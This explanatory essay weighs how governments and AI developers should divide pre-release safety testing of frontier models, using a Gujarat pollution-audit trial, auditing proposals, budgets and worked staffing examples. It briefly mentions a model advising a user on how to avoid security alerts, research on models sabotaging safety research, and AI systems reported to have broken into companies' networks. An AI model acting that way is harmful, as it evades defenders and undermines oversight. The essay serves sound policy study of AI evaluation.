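Developers have a financial interest in finding that their models are safe enough to release. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much such an interest can distort results and whether different rules can help. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

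In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | Negotiated with the plant | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
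| Checks on accuracy | Very few | An independent team repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent independent teams to some of the plants under the usual rules. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

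Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors. The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The trial shows that a tester's incentives can strongly affect what it reports, even when the rules threaten severe penalties for cheating. The 29% figure does not measure how often AI developers misreport their results, and there is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic falsified the scores they published for o1 or Sonnet. But a developer can reach a reassuring result without lying, for example by stopping its elicitation work early.

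The government institutes already have one of Gujarat's safeguards, since the companies they test don't pay them. But taking part is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have less reason than others to do it. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of plants in the trial didn't submit a report in a given year.

Measurements are also harder to repeat for AI models than for pollution. In Gujarat, the independent teams measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks, so a consistent gap pointed to false reporting. OpenAI and the institutes got different rankings for o1, but differences in model version, tasks and scaffold could explain this without any dishonesty.

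A government could check a random sample of a developer's published scores. The developer would hand over the exact model version, tasks and scaffold behind the scores, and the government would rerun 20% of the tests without saying in advance which ones. If the developer had misreported five results, and each had a 20% chance of selection, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. These checks would make false reporting riskier with modest extra testing, but they wouldn't reveal an ability that the developer's tests had missed.

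The drop in pollution probably depended on the regulator's power to fine or close plants that exceeded the limits. With that threat, accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up. The US institute has no comparable power, so its accurate reports may have less effect.

### Auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private auditing system for the most advanced developers, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "checking their own homework". Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential sources such as training records, staff interviews and the model's internal workings. They would also examine how the company uses its models internally and makes safety decisions, which a test of a single model can't cover.

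The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves deeper access and less reliance on what the company says. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. By this standard, a government test that relies on the developer's word about which model it supplied gives fairly low assurance.

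Brundage and colleagues want to avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. They propose disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call urgently for payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and for a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These rules would matter for government testers too, since staff move between the institutes and the companies.

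Some of the co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal is also largely untested. But it would address some problems that more government tests alone can't. For example, auditors could read a developer's unpublished results and see whether it reported only the reassuring ones. A second team testing the model from outside couldn't find this out.

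### Reruns, new tasks or stronger elicitation

If the first tests found that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a second test usually adds most by using stronger elicitation. The model may have the ability but have failed because the testers didn't draw it out. Repeating the same tests, or running new tasks through the same weak scaffold, is unlikely to reveal this. For o1, the most useful addition would have been more time with a repaired version of the model and a scaffold that suited it.

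New tasks add most when a model has already done well on earlier ones. They can show how far the ability extends, as with OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on recent vulnerabilities, whereas more elicitation can't improve a perfect score.

Exact reruns of a developer's tests add the least new information about a model's abilities. They are mainly useful for checking the developer's reporting, and rerunning a random sample of them is enough for that. A government with only a few weeks to test should therefore spend most of that time trying to get the model to succeed where the developer reported failure, using methods the developer didn't try.

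## What repetition costs and what else the capacity could do

When a government tests a subject that the developer has already covered, it has less time for subjects that nobody has covered. How much this matters depends on how scarce its testers are and how dangerous the neglected subjects might be.

### Money, people and models

Congress gave the US institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little for the institute's assigned work. He offered one amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year and another to remove the cap on hiring "critical technical experts". He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right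 numbers.

A $10 million budget would pay for 40 experts and nothing else if each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, which is an assumed figure. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 calls the institute "tiny" and reports that people have left. Its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. But the budget understates the resources used in an American test, because other agencies lend people. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, evaluators from across the government may take part. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the institute convenes.

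The UK institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, whose budget the AP put at about one-eighth of the British one. In an undated profile from about mid-2026, UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million a year and says it has more than 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a single sum rather than a yearly one.

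Extra money may not bring in testers quickly. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, and a government can't count on finding hundreds more people willing to do the same.

The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, after about two years of testing. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The two counts may not be comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations.

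### What one test uses

Neither institute appears to have published the full cost of a pre-deployment test. The best guide to the time involved is AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), which describes three levels of testing.

| Level | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks including checks and a report |
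| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one level triggers testing at the next, so experts spend their time only where the automated tests have found something. The UK institute called this an ideal it was still working towards. The scheme fails if an automated test misses a dangerous ability, and the institute didn't know how often that would happen.

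AISI's later work gives more reason to worry about this. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from early 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A first test with the 10 million token limit would have recorded all of these as failures.

Even at the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 in computing on average and always less than $60. If that average held for all 95 of the institute's short hacking tasks, ten attempts at each would cost about $9,500. Three weeks' salary for ten people at the top of the institute's ordinary pay scale would cost about £84,000, or roughly $110,000. Skilled people are therefore the scarcer resource, at least for short tasks.

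Computing costs will matter more as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. Costs also depend on the scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. The UK institute could afford that, but it would take a large share of its American counterpart's budget.

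Testers can save some of this money without testing fewer subjects. In 2026 the UK institute released optstop, a tool that continues a test only where the results are not yet precise.

Repeated testing also creates risk and work for developers. They often give the US institute models with reduced or no safeguards, and every additional tester who holds such a model adds another way for it to leak or do damage. Their engineers also have to set up access, answer questions and respond to findings. OpenAI met the UK institute about once a week for months, which would be a heavier burden for a small company. No developer appears to have published how many hours this work takes.

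### The case that repetition is wasteful

UK AISI lists nine skills that matter for cyberattacks. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI write that US AISI's tasks mainly tested two of these skills, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Much of UK AISI's suite tested the same two, and OpenAI had run more than 100 capture-the-flag tasks. The three teams therefore spent much of their limited time with o1 on similar skills.

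Neither institute tested social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They barely tested malicious code, which one passage of the report lists as untested, although another mentions two tasks. Only two British tasks were at expert level, and none were at the level of a state's hackers. The US institute's own list of gaps includes activities that make up much of a real attack: writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, scouting a target, customising malware, moving through a network and evading its defences.

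A third set of exploitation tasks reveals little about these gaps if a model's skills are uneven. In October 2024 the UK institute wrote that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one wasn't enough to judge the others. Two months later, the report on o1 described a model's skills as usually correlated across tasks. If the correlation is strong, the gaps matter less. But social engineering depends more on persuasion than on code, so an exploitation score probably doesn't predict it well.

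A small piece of extra work suggests what the institutes could have done with more time. Testers probing o1-preview found that it could warn a user when a technique it had recommended might set off security alerts, and then advise on how to avoid them. This finding would interest anyone defending a network, but a capture-the-flag score wouldn't have shown it.

The argument is stronger in 2026, because more private testers have started evaluating AI's hacking skills. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that Irregular had released a new set of tests covering steps such as reaching a restricted network, and that the companies Wiz and Vals AI were developing similar ones. A government with $10 million to spend could easily end up paying for the fifth or sixth test of the same skill.

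Stopping the repetition wouldn't fill every gap, though. The UK institute considers tasks at the level of state hackers inherently difficult to automate, because those hackers are sophisticated and well resourced. To fill that gap, it would need new methods as well as available staff.

### Subjects with little public testing in late 2026

Some of the gaps from 2024 have narrowed. For example, the UK institute's Cooling Tower range now covers one kind of critical infrastructure. Other gaps remain, judging by UK AISI's list of publications as of late October 2026 and the US institute's releases.

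| Subject | Published government work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None on the UK institute's list | Any test of a named model |
| Social engineering | A British method for testing help with fraud and cybercrime, and studies of persuasion | Results for named models before release |
| Biology and chemistry | British studies of specialised biological AI tools | Recent results for named general-purpose models |
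| AI research | British work on whether models would sabotage safety research | Recent results on how well models do the research |

The institutes may be testing some of these areas in secret. The New York Times reported that the UK institute shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

New money won't necessarily go to these gaps. In October the British government announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This should help Britain notice an outbreak sooner, but it isn't a programme to test whether those companies' models could help cause one.

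### The case for a second look

Testing twice for the most severe risks may be justified even when other subjects go untested. Failing to detect a model's ability to help with biological weapons could contribute to a very large number of deaths, so a second test could be worth running even if it caught only a third of the abilities the first one missed.

A government also needs practice in a subject before it can judge a developer's claims about it. Someone who has never graded open-ended biology answers would struggle to tell whether a developer's grading was too lenient, and someone who has never built a scaffold might not think to ask whether a bad one had lowered the model's score. Reading system cards doesn't teach these skills well. If the institutes tested only subjects that developers don't cover, they would gradually lose the ability to review developers' evaluations.

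A government needs to build this expertise before an emergency. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. It could move that quickly because it already had tasks, software and two years of scores from earlier models for comparison. If Britain had left hacking tests to developers, its ministers would have had little more than Anthropic's own account that week.

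Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded the institute, told the Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". This is a good reason for governments to have their own testers, but it doesn't mean they should test every model in every subject. Running an existing automated suite on each new model keeps the comparison scores up to date at little cost. Expert red-teaming and laboratory studies are much more expensive, and a government could save them for models that look unusual.

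### What governments can test that developers can't

Governments hold secret information about weapons, attackers and weaknesses in their own defences. The UK institute noted in 2024 that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires such highly sensitive knowledge. A developer can hire former officials, but those officials can't use classified information in its tests without permission.

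Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI tested o1 on nuclear questions using unclassified information, and acknowledged in the system card that a full assessment would need the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models and build a classifier that tells dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

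The US institute's agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified environments. Government specialists could write questions based on classified information, run the model on a secure network and tell the developer only whether the model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

A classified test repeats very little of the developer's work, even when both cover the same subject. But a developer that can't see the test can't point out mistakes in it, such as an ambiguous prompt.

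A government's access to secret knowledge doesn't by itself make testing models for nuclear risks the best use of its time. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply, so even a model that knew a great deal might not bring many people much closer to building one. Government testers would have to weigh this against being the only ones who can do the work properly.

### Four ways to divide the work

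Governments and developers could share the work in at least four ways:

- In full parallel testing, the government runs its own complete test of every subject that the developer has covered.
- With spot checks, it reruns a sample of the developer's tests and spends the rest of its time elsewhere.
- With shared tasks, both sides use the same questions and exercises but run them separately.
- Under a division by domain, each subject belongs to one tester.

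The joint tests of 2024 came closest to full parallel testing. That October, the UK institute defended the general idea, writing of the "immense and compound value" of tackling evaluation from several angles. But in the same document, the institute says it tries to choose areas where government has special expertise and others aren't already working, which is an argument for dividing the subjects.

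The Gujarat trial relied on spot checks, and Brundage and colleagues propose related checks for AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors would apply a similar idea to the government's own standards. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers both manageable, partly because the research centres already have contracts with the Defense Department.

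The UK institute has done the most to make shared tasks practical. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to build and run tests, along with dozens of ready-made tests. The US institute ran Cybench on o1 with agents based on Inspect, after fixing faults in some of the public tasks. If testers share such repairs, others don't have to find the same faults again. But a mistake in the shared software could affect the results of everyone who uses it.

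| Arrangement | What it saves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full parallel testing | Nothing | Neglected subjects stay neglected |
| Spot checks | Most of the time spent on repeated work | The government misses whatever the developer's tests were too weak to find |
| Shared tasks, separate runs | The time spent writing tasks | A bad task misleads both testers |
| Division by domain | All repeated work | Nobody catches a tester's mistake |

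Suppose a government has 60 staff weeks to test a model, such as 15 people for four weeks. The developer has tested hacking, biology and AI research, and nobody has tested nuclear weapons or social engineering. A full test of one subject takes 20 staff weeks, a separate run of shared tasks takes ten, and a spot check takes four. These numbers are invented to illustrate what else the government could test under each arrangement.

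| Arrangement | Hacking | Biology | AI research | Nuclear | Social engineering | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parallel testing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spot checks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Shared tasks, separate runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Division by domain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

To compare a second test with a first one, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an undiscovered dangerous ability in any given subject. Suppose also that any tester would miss such an ability 30% of the time, and that a second tester would catch 35% of what the developer missed.

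- Second test of biology: 10% × 30% × 35% ≈ 1%
- First test of social engineering: 10% × 70% = 7%

The first test of a new subject is nearly seven times as likely as a second biology test to find an unknown danger. The second biology test is still the better choice if an undetected danger in biology would be more than about seven times as harmful as one in the new subject. That seems plausible, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than a wave of convincing scam emails. If the second tester's methods were different enough to catch 70% of the dangers the developer missed, an undetected danger in biology would need to be only a little over three times as harmful.

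The government could also mix these arrangements. It could run a full test on biology because of its severity, and another on nuclear weapons because developers lack the secret knowledge. Each would take 20 staff weeks. Spot checks of hacking and AI research would take eight more and keep some skill in both. The remaining 12 could go to following up surprising results. This plan leaves out social engineering, and a government that saw scams as the more pressing danger might drop the nuclear weapons test instead.

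### How the American focus on hacking moves the overlap

In 2024 the US institute repeated developers' work in three subjects. The voluntary tests that the White House finalised in August 2026 measure only hacking, as Rozen reported. That focus is understandable, since the tests came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other companies' networks. But it puts the new American effort where developers, the UK institute and private companies were already working. The overlap has therefore grown in hacking and probably shrunk in biology and AI research, though the US institute still lists biosecurity among its concerns.

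The overlap in test questions has probably shrunk even in hacking. In 2024 anyone could run the same Cybench tasks as the US institute, but the 2026 benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much it adds. The National Security Agency may have used what it knows about foreign hackers to write tasks at their level, which might fill one of the largest gaps in the 2024 tests. Or it may have written harder capture-the-flag tasks, which might add little to the many tests that already exist.

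Britain could leave hacking tests to the Americans and move its own staff to biology or AI research. In theory this would save a lot of duplicated work, and the two institutes cooperated well enough in July 2026 to publish a joint hacking assessment of Kimi K3. But Britain would then depend on results that Washington might not share, and the White House's request that autumn to keep new models from British testers shows how quickly cooperation can break down. The move would also end the only regular public government reports on the hacking abilities of American models.
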